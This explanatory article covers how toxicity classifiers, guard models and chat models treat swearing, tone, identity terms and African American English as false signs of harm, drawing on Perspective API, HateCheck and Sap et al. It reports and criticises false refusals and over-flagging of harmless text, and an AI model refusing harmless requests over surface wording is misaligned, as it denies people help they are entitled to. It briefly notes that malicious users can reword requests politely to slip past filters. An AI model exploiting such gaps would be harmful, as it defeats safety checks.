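# Tone, profanity and dialect as false signals in detecting harmful requests

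## How systems decide that a request is harmful, and how tone can mislead them

Online platforms and AI companies use automated systems to screen text for harm. A forum may hold back an abusive comment, and a chatbot may decline to explain how to break into someone's email account. Developers usually train these systems on texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless. The system learns which features of the wording correlate with the labels, and these can include anger, swearing, slang and dialect. A system that relies on such features flags harmless messages because they sound rough, and it misses harmful requests that sound pleasant.

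### The systems and where they sit

A toxicity classifier scores a piece of text, usually between 0 and 1, for how rude, abusive or hateful it is. Websites use these scores to moderate comments. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents two typical uses. The forum can flag a post whose score passes a threshold, or it can ask the writer to confirm before the post goes up. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind a well-known scoring service, the Perspective API, lists a tool that the New York Times uses to help human moderators review comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day.

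*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, adopts a common definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Under that definition, a high score for a rude comment is correct, but it becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of harm.

A guard model is a separate model that labels a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, as safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one that returns several labels at once: safe or unsafe, whether the chatbot refused, which of 14 categories of harm apply, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies the prompt uses to try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Fixed rules turn these labels into a verdict. For instance, if the guard model puts a prompt in a harm category,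 the prompt counts as unsafe even if the model also labeled it safe.

What counts as unsafe depends on the policy behind the labels. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) records that NVIDIA's Aegis, a scheme of harm categories, has a category for profanity, so a swear word is enough for text to count as unsafe under that scheme. Meta's Llama Guard follows Meta's usage policy and gives heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares Llama Guard with two other guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, while Llama Guard had only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. The guard models' verdicts also correlated with a plain list of blocked words.

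Finally, the chat model itself can refuse. It reads the conversation and any instructions from the company that runs the product, then gives its decision as an ordinary reply, without a score. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists judging a request harmful from "superficial features" among the faults to avoid. When a chat model declines a harmless request, the error is called a false refusal.

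One message may pass through more than one of these systems. Anthropic says that automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. Requests flagged by the biology classifier go to Opus 5, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If no classifier flags a request, Fable 5 handles it and may still decline.

### Emotion, swearing, register and dialect

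Asking how to reset a home router is harmless however the request is worded. Someone may express negative emotion without swearing, by writing that they have been trying for two hours and are about to throw the router out of the window, or swear without anger, as in "this router is fucking brilliant, how do I reset it?" Discourse's documentation gives a similar example of a post, "I f*****g love you man", that the standard toxicity model flags at its default threshold.

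Register is the level of formality. "How 2 reset router pls" and "I should be grateful for instructions on resetting the device" differ mainly in register. Dialect is the grammar and vocabulary that a community shares. African American English, for example, is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A speaker may write "my router be dropping the connection", where "be" marks repeated action and is not a sign of anger or carelessness.

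Tone, profanity and dialect often occur together in real text, which makes their separate effects hard to study. If an experimenter turns a calm, formal request into an angry one full of slang and swearing, and the system's verdict changes, nobody can tell which change caused it.

Topic words such as "bomb" or "kill" are more closely related to harm than tone is, because they concern what a person is asking about. They can also mislead, since people make bath bombs and programmers kill processes. A developer may even block a whole topic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The size of that safety margin is debatable, but the danger of the subject is a reason to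 have one, and no comparable danger seems to justify a similar margin around slang.

### Spurious signals: a worked example

A spurious signal, or shortcut, is a feature that is correlated with the harmful label in the training data but does not make a text harmful. In an invented training set of 1,000 texts, 200 contain swearing, and 160 of those are harmful. Of the other 800, 80 are harmful. A very simple system flags every text that contains swearing and passes the rest. The table shows how that rule performs on the training data and then in use, where fewer texts contain swearing and most of those that do are harmless.

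| | Training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that swear | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful texts among them | 160 | 5 |
| Texts that do not swear | 800 | 900 |
| Harmful texts among them | 80 | 45 |
| Accuracy of the rule | 88% | 86% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 40 of 760 | 95 of 950 |
| Harmful texts missed | 80 of 240 | 45 of 50 |

In training, the rule classifies 160 harmful texts and 720 harmless ones correctly, for an accuracy of 88%. In use, it classifies 5 harmful texts and 855 harmless ones correctly, for an accuracy of 86%, while a system that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. A developer who watched only accuracy would see a drop of two points, even though the rule now flags all 95 harmless texts that contain swearing and misses nine in ten harmful texts. Swearing no longer helps identify harmful texts, because 5% of texts are harmful whether or not they contain it.

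Training data contains so much harmful swearing partly because harmful text is rare. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up no more than 3% of tweets, and *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, reports that 2.9% of user messages are toxic. Someone who builds a training set from random samples has to label many harmless texts to find a few harmful ones, so dataset builders often search for words and topics they already associate with abuse. The search itself ties those words to the harmful label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this kind of correlation induced, because it comes from a difference between the data and the world. Other spurious correlations also exist in the world, so better sampling would not remove them.

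Researchers disagree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that the link is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal notion. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not hold in new data. Other complaints were that the feature is irrelevant to the task, that a human would not use it, or that using it does harm. The last objection matters here because it can apply even to a real and stable correlation. Bell and Wang give the example of minority group names, which correlate with toxicity because much online abuse targets those groups. A model that uses this correlation will penalize people who mention the groups innocently.

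### Contrast pairs and error rates by group

A contrast pair directly tests for a shortcut. In one form, the two texts share surface features but differ in harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reprints a pair from the hate speech test suite HateCheck: "That's a great fucking idea" and "What is it with you fucking women?". The swearing rule flags both, so it gets one right and one wrong. It will do the same on every pair built this way, so its accuracy drops from 86% to 50% on these pairs, no better than chance.

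In the other form, the two texts mean the same thing but are worded differently, like the polite and profane versions of the router question. The verdict should stay the same, but the swearing rule changes it every time. Both forms are necessary, because a system that allows every request never changes its verdict, so it does perfectly on pairs with the same meaning and fails only on pairs that differ in harm.

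A system that looks at one message alone cannot distinguish some harmful messages from harmless ones with the same wording. Sabadin and colleagues (two of whom work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety detection systems) constructed an example around the sentence "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old may be grooming the child, while an older sibling may send it about a surprise present. A system needs to know who is writing to whom to tell these cases apart.

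The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a system flags. In the worked example, the rate in use is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Suppose that 190 of the harmless texts come from a community whose members swear casually, and that 57 of those texts contain a swear word. The other 760 come from everyone else, and 38 of those contain a swear word. The rule's false positive rate is then 30% for the community and 5% for everyone else, even though it is 10% overall.

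In such comparisons, a low false positive rate can mean only that a system recognizes nothing in a group's language, harmful or harmless, so the comparison must also include the share of harmful texts that the system misses. Small samples can also produce gaps between groups by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language groups that a system serves equally well, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 cases they differed by 4.6 points. They estimate that detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

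### Is tone legitimate evidence?

There is a serious case for using tone, because systems cannot observe a user's intentions and have to rely on evidence. If hostile users are malicious more often than calm ones, hostility is evidence, and a system that ignores it will miss some harm it could have caught. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, even an unverified explanation from a user can make a malicious reading of a request more or less likely. *ShareChat* also reports that, on every platform it measured, conversations with more toxic user messages had more toxic replies, although a request for abusive text can score as toxic whatever the writer's mood.

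How much should tone count, then? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of harm, given swearing = odds of harm × (share of harmful texts that swear ÷ share of harmless texts that swear)

The ratio in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. In the training data above, it is (160/240) ÷ (40/760), or about 12.7, which raises the probability of harm from 24% to 80%. In use, it is (5/50) ÷ (95/950), or 1, so swearing should not change the estimate. If swearing had kept its strength of 12.7 but harmful texts had fallen to 5% of the total, the probability of harm for a text containing swearing would be 40%. Most of the people flagged would then be harmless.

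The first objection to relying on tone is that its correlation with harm may not hold where the system is used. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 10,166 prompts that people had sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The researchers kept half of the prompts for training and measured performance on the hand-labeled part of the other half. A language model trained on Jigsaw's data found 19% of the toxic prompts and under 5% of the jailbreaks. The same model trained on chatbot prompts found 68.7% and 83.5%, respectively. Tone accounts for only part of that gap, since people post opinions on social media but give chatbots questions and instructions. Lin and colleagues do note that the older classifiers can miss harmful content beneath "seemingly friendly" requests.

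More direct evidence comes from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an audit of 777,453 English conversations with 25 chat models. It separates insults and threats against the assistant from jailbreaks and requests for harmful content. Jailbreaks cluster in the user's first message, while insults and threats build up as the session goes on, which looks more like frustration than planning. This difference in timing doesn't show how often the same person does both. Hostility also varied 13-fold between models, mainly because of differences in the first message, before the model had answered. Different services evidently attract different users, so a developer who measures a link between tone and malice on one service cannot assume it holds on another.

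A second reply is that tone is easy to change. Once a system penalizes rudeness, a malicious user who notices can rewrite the request politely in a few seconds, while a frustrated customer has no reason to think politeness matters and keeps swearing. Tone therefore becomes least useful for detecting the people the system should catch. Anthropic describes the same behavior in biology, where sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Careless or impulsive people will not bother with disguise, and one of them may state a plan to hurt someone in a hostile message. In that case the evidence is the plan, which would be just as strong in a calm message.

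The remaining objection is that the errors fall unevenly, even if the correlation is real and nobody games it. Flags for swearing fall on communities that swear casually, and flags for dialect fall on its speakers. Classifiers trained on widely used hate speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Someone who has done nothing wrong loses a comment or an answer because of what other people who write like them have done. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on what the system does next. A prompt that asks a forum user to reconsider a post takes only a moment to read, and a forum meant for civil discussion has good reason to respond to rudeness itself. Withholding medical information from a frightened person who swears requires a much stronger justification, which a ratio anywhere near 1 does not provide.

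## Swear words and toxicity scores: the Perspective API

Jigsaw launched the Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for moderating comments. A website sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score. The site can also request separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit language and identity attacks, meaning attacks on people because of who they are. At its peak, the service processed 500 million requests a day (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*). Researchers also adopted it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it.

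### From raters' judgments to a score

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment almost as Garg and colleagues do, as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and could well drive people away. To train the model, Jigsaw collected comments from sources such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and raters marked each one as toxic or not. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that if 6 out of 10 raters called a comment toxic, its label was 0.6. The model learned to predict these labels for new comments. Conversation AI, the research project behind the model, described an early version as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. A friendly comment is more similar to those comments if it contains a swear word.

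The scores are easy to misread. The published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters accepted either one, so a rater could mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone. Jigsaw also scaled the scores as if half of all comments were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in most discussions, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a comment is toxic. The score also does not measure how severe the comment is.

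Jigsaw did not document who the raters were, although people differ in what they call toxic. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* found that the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. Participants who regularly saw others being targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had got used to it.

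### A swear word in a friendly sentence

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues added a common swear word to each of five sentences that were not hateful. In "Oh damn!", the stronger word replaced "damn". The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Original score | Score with the swear word |
|---|---|---|
| You are great | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| I love you | 0.02 | 0.77 |
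| I am so tired | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Food is amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Oh damn! | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Some researchers count any text that scores above 0.7 as toxic. At that threshold, none of the original sentences counts as toxic, but four of the five altered ones do. The test used hand-picked sentences, so it shows that one word can move a score this far but not how often that happens in real comments. The researchers who ran the test also found that friendly wording lowered scores.

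A larger test in the same paper used tweets that people had labeled offensive but not hateful. The researchers rebuilt several published classifiers and ran five of them on these tweets. Four of the five were wrong on more than half the tweets. The two trained on Wikipedia comments labeled as personal attacks classified 60% and 64% of the tweets as attacks, and the two trained on racist and sexist tweets classified 64% and 77% as hateful.

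The fifth classifier called only 11% of the tweets hateful, but this was because it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. Its vocabulary was so small that it did not recognize over 40% of the words in an average tweet. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the labels behind these classifiers captured offensiveness more than hate. That seems right, though a classifier trained to find personal attacks is not clearly wrong to flag an offensive tweet, since the tweet may attack someone.

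### Words that name a group

Words that are not rude at all could also affect Perspective's toxicity scores. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017 the service gave "I am a man" a score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" a score of 0.42, and that it improved a great deal over the next three years.

Users found that Jigsaw's model scored harmless comments mentioning race, religion or gender as toxic. The model had done well on its test data, and the team had audited the raters' labels for accuracy, but neither of these usual checks had caught the problem. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how a second audit traced the errors to the training data.

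*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and three colleagues at Jigsaw, explains why a toxicity model gave a high score to "I am a gay man". They studied a research model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 ÷ 0.5). Even if every label was correct, the model would still learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

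To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. For each term, they added enough passages of each length to bring the share of toxic texts back to the average. They accounted for length because toxic comments tend to be short. They didn't have to label the passages by hand, because a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia.

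To measure the result, they put identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ..." and "I hate all ...", which gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. Adding the targeted examples cut this total from 74.13 to 52.94, or 29%, while adding random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, went from 0.960 to 0.959. However, most of the unevenness remained, and template sentences are much simpler than real comments.

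### Drag queens and white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of their accounts scored higher for toxicity than white nationalists' accounts.

The researchers attribute this partly to mock impoliteness, a term from queer linguistics. LGBTQ people may insult each other playfully, which linguists have described as a way of coping with hostility from outsiders. The insults are friendly because of who says them to whom, but Perspective scores only the text.

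An account's overall toxicity level does not by itself show that Perspective made a mistake. Drag queens may swear more on Twitter, and a white nationalist may write calmly. The tweets themselves provide stronger evidence, because Dias Oliva and colleagues found conventionally offensive words in them that had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. Their paper includes ten replies to hate that Perspective wrongly flagged and ten politely worded hateful texts that it missed. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* has since tested newer systems on these examples.

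### Which shortcuts more data removes

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) found in *HateCheck* that systems performed very differently on harmless swearing and on reclaimed slurs, which shows that the systems did not react to all rough language in the same way. The researchers interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless text. For every case, at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

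They tested Perspective, a commercial rival called SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT that they had trained on different sets of labeled tweets. The four systems were right 98% to 100% of the time on harmless swearing, such as "I wish someone could get me the fuck out of here", but only 18.5% to 39.5% of the time on reclaimed slurs. The table gives these results as the share of each kind of text that a system flagged as hateful, next to the share for the matching hateful texts.

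| System | Hateful swearing | Harmless swearing | Hateful slurs | Reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first tweet collection | 82.9% | 1.0% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| BERT, second tweet collection | 72.9% | 0% | 41.0% | 66.7% |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 100% | 2.0% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| SiftNinja | 1.4% | 0% | 50.0% | 81.5% |

Three of the systems separated hateful from harmless swearing well. SiftNinja flagged almost nothing, so its perfect score on harmless swearing means little. Every system flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The sentences in the two slur tests differ in more than their intent, so the small gaps may not be meaningful, but these results give no evidence that any system could distinguish hateful uses of slurs from reclaimed ones.

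Perspective's good results on swearing in HateCheck do not show that Jigsaw had fixed the earlier problem. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's identity attack score, while the 2018 swear-word test used its toxicity score, and "I fucking love you" can get a high score for toxicity and a low one for identity attack. The two BERT models' good results also need caution, because the models were trained on data in which the researchers had labeled offensive tweets as non-hateful.

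Only the hateful examples of swearing in HateCheck name a group, so a system could tell them from the harmless ones by looking for a group's name next to a swear word. Perspective flagged 46% of positive statements about groups, such as "I love" followed by a group's name, which suggests that it relied on such names to some extent. A harder test would include friendly sentences with both a swear word and a group's name.

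Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference between swearing and slurs to the supply of examples. Training data contains plenty of harmless swearing for a model to learn from, but few slurs used in solidarity. HateCheck's results for individual words fit this explanation. Perspective correctly classified none of the 51 cases with the N-word or two anti-gay slurs, but 23 of the 30 with "queer" or "bitch". The first BERT model correctly classified 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the N-word and none of the 15 uses of "queer". The second correctly classified none of the uses of the N-word and 11 of the uses of "queer". The two models had the same architecture but were trained on different tweets, so the training data evidently determined which words each model treated as hateful.

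The first model may have learned that the N-word is usually harmless, rather than learned to distinguish reclaimed uses from attacks. If so, it would also miss attacks that use the word. More data can reverse a shortcut without removing it, and a developer who tests only harmless texts would mistake the reversal for success.

More data therefore seems most likely to work when harmless examples are common and the text itself shows that they are harmless. Developers easily got thousands of neutral sentences about gay people from Wikipedia, but it has no comparable collection of examples of friends greeting each other with slurs. Developers would have to collect those from the communities concerned, and raters from outside might label them as hate, which would strengthen the shortcut.

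Some cases would remain difficult even with perfect labels. "We fought hard for queer rights" is clearly harmless, but whether a one-line greeting containing a slur is harmful may depend entirely on who sent it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which compares Perspective's identity attack scores with human annotators' judgments, found some of the largest disagreements in posts that repeat or combine slurs. The annotators could see that a writer was quoting hate or reclaiming a word. Another disagreement came from a British slang word for a cigarette that is also an anti-gay slur, and training on more British text might well fix that error.

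### The case for scoring rudeness

Jigsaw could fairly object to much of this criticism on the grounds that Perspective measures rudeness. Swearing is often rude, so on this view it is part of what the system is supposed to find rather than a spurious signal, and a high score for a text full of swearing is correct. A newspaper that wants civil comments may not care whether a reader who swears is hateful. Perspective's stated uses are also fairly modest: giving writers feedback, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter what they see. Gröndahl and colleagues concede that whether toxicity should include all offensive text is a subjective judgment.

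The objection holds when a stranger swears at someone in a comment section. It is weaker for "You are fucking great", since few people would leave a discussion because of a compliment. If playful insults between drag queens help people cope with hostility, they may keep those people in the conversation. In such cases the high score is wrong even by Perspective's own definition.

The score may also be a poor measure of rudeness in general. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared it with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are truly uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the system finds. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so it is unclear how often toxicity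 makes people leave.

The objection fails when someone uses the score to decide who is hateful or dangerous. Rudeness is then only a proxy for hate or danger, so swearing is a spurious signal even if the score measures rudeness perfectly. A moderator who searched for extremists by checking the highest-scoring accounts first would reach some drag queens before some white nationalists.

Perspective can give a hateful text a lower toxicity score when it contains a slur. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with either slurs or ordinary names for groups. On average, the versions with slurs got lower scores, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. This is probably because Perspective did not recognize some slurs as references to a group. The N-word was an exception and nearly always raised the score. A team that compared 275,000 posts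 from the white nationalist forum Stormfront with other online speech argued in VentureBeat that moderation should not rely on civility alone (*To truly target hate speech, moderation must extend beyond civility*, 2022).

The same scoring error can also hurt different people, depending on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives a high score to every comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people can no longer discuss the subject there. If moderators read high-scoring comments first and publish each one as they approve it, those comments appear sooner, which is unfair to everyone else. If the site publishes all approved comments together, the error may make no difference to the writers.

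### The shutdown and the research that relied on Perspective

Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It is not offering users direct help to move to another service.

Losing Perspective matters to researchers because many studies rely on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and classed 83 as testing Perspective against other detectors. Another 50 used its scores to study online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter training text for such models. Some of these papers asked about hate speech or AI safety but reported toxicity scores without mentioning that toxicity is not the same as either. Their conclusions are open to the objections above, whether or not the service continues.

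Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a number, so the same text could get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) tested this by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets that researchers use to check whether language models produce toxic text. Average toxicity in February 2023 was 34% lower than in the original 2020 scores. About 10,000 snippets had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. The 2017 and 2018 scores for "I am a woman" and "You are great" also came from older versions, and may differ greatly from what the current one would give.

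A subtler problem arises when researchers use Perspective both to filter a language model's training text and to evaluate the finished model. If the filter wrongly removes reclaimed slurs and African American English, the model trains on less of both and probably produces less of both. Perspective then gives the model's output a low toxicity score, so the filter's mistake looks like an improvement in safety. Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on how researchers used the tool and on its known biases, but they did not measure the size of the effect.

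They suggest that researchers save their scores before the shutdown, along with the date and the threshold they used. They have also released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They want any successor to be open, have numbered versions and take into account who is speaking to whom. None of the existing classifiers they considered meets all their requirements. Detoxify, an open alternative trained on Jigsaw's data, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

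They also credit Jigsaw with publishing its training data, its papers and even its own evidence of bias, which is why outsiders know so much about Perspective's faults. Companies that publish nothing may have worse systems. But the archive covers only texts that someone has already scored. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, as Hartmann and colleagues ask, nobody will be able to test after December how adding a swear word to a new sentence changes Perspective's score.

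## African American English in hate speech training data

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for two sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him", and speakers of the dialect do not take the sentence as an insult. A classifier that penalizes it may be reacting to the dialect or only to the swear word. Training on more examples of harmless swearing might fix the problem if swearing is the only cause, but it won't be enough if AAE spelling and grammar also raise the score.

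### Estimating the dialect of a tweet

Twitter does not record what dialect a person writes in, so most of this research estimates it. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the standard tool from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users sent in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet's location to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they then averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas the user tweeted from.

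Their model has four lists of word probabilities, one for each group. It treats every tweet as a mixture of the four lists and initially assumes that the mixture resembles the population where the author tweets. It then adjusts the lists and mixtures together until they fit the tweets. A tweet's AAE score is roughly the share of its words that the model assigns to the Black-aligned list, so someone in a mostly Black neighborhood can still write a tweet with a low score.

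Blodgett and colleagues checked the lists against what linguists know about the dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 fitted the Black-aligned list. One of them, "iont" for "I don't", was 931 times as likely there as elsewhere. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common among users with mostly Black-aligned language as among those with mostly white-aligned language.

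The score is still a poor guide to any one tweet or person. Many Black Americans do not use AAE, some people who are not Black do, and Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the AAE score and users' self-reported race. The model counts single words and ignores their order. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gives "She at the library studying" as an example of AAE grammar, but every word in it is standard, so word counts give little sign that it is AAE. One tweet in Ghimire's data consists only of "Smh" (shaking my head) and scored 90% for AAE.

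Later studies usually keep only tweets or users that score above 80% or 90%. But the AAE constructions that Blodgett and colleagues searched for were most common in tweets scoring 70% to 80% and rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. Black, Hispanic and younger people were also over-represented among users in Twitter's early years, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017).

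### What the labels contain

Sap and colleagues applied this model to two widely used collections of labeled tweets. The Davidson collection has 24,783 tweets, gathered by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech. Annotators labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta collection has 99,996 tweets, some random and others chosen because they seemed likely to be abusive. Its labels are hateful, abusive, spam and normal.

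In the Davidson collection, the AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label but −0.06 with the more serious "hate speech" label. In the Founta collection, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive" but only 0.14 with the more serious "hateful". Annotators evidently treated AAE tweets as rude much more often than as hateful.

The weak correlation between African American English (AAE) and the "hateful" label came mostly from the N-word with an "-a" ending, which Black speakers often use in a friendly way. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing it, the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05. No single word explained the stronger correlations with other labels. Leaving out tweets with "fucking" raised the correlation between AAE and "abusive", because the word is a strong sign of that label but is not especially common in AAE. However, the researchers removed only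 one word at a time, so several swear words together could still account for much of the correlation.

### How annotators' knowledge and beliefs affect the labels

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would label the tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 1,351 tweets from the two collections. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each group gave five ratings per tweet. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

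| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. They are hard to interpret because workers in the second and third groups also read in their instructions that the N-word with an "-a" ending and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless among Black speakers. Some workers may simply have followed that hint. Sap and colleagues add that people may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about 75% of the workers were white. Nobody had independently established which tweets were offensive, so fewer flags do not necessarily mean more accurate labels. Still, a short note about context reduced "yes" answers about whether a tweet could offend someone by more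 than a fifth.

Annotators' beliefs are another possible source of bias. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts. Five were in AAE, five expressed anti-Black views and five contained swearing, with no overlap. The participants also answered questions about their politics and values, including a standard set that measures racist beliefs.

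People with higher scores for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the beliefs predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly either.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing collections. The AAE posts in this study could also contain swear words or slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. For posts with the N-word ending in "-a", the link between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong as for AAE posts in general (a coefficient of 0.47 against 0.21). Annotators' beliefs seem to affect how they rate particular words in AAE posts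 more than how they rate the dialect itself.

If Black and white annotators rate AAE posts alike, as this result suggests, recruiting more Black annotators may not change the labels much. But the first study had only five AAE posts, and 13% of its participants were Black. It also asked people for their own opinions, while the annotators of many existing collections worked from detailed definitions.

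### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues (2019) also examined how the bias carried over into classifiers. They trained one classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets outside its training data. The table shows the share of tweets each classifier mislabeled, by estimated dialect.

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: called offensive, though annotators had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
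| Founta: called abusive, though annotators had not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson: called neither, though annotators had chosen a harmful label | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: called normal, though annotators had chosen another label | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers flagged too many AAE tweets and let too many white-aligned tweets through. A developer who checked only accuracy could have missed this, because the Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had labeled most of the collection offensive, so a classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would usually agree with them.

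The 46.3% figure needs some caution because it is based on few tweets. Sap and colleagues held back 15% of the collection for testing, which leaves about 840 tweets without the "offensive" label, and only some of those were in AAE. Some were also hate speech, so labeling them offensive did not harm an innocent writer. The Founta test set had about 13 times as many tweets without the label and showed an even larger relative gap. Both rates were also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeated the mistake was counted as correct.

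The researchers then ran the classifiers on tweets from the corpus used to build the dialect model, which had not been collected to find abuse. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. These results are the source of the common claim that classifiers are twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive.

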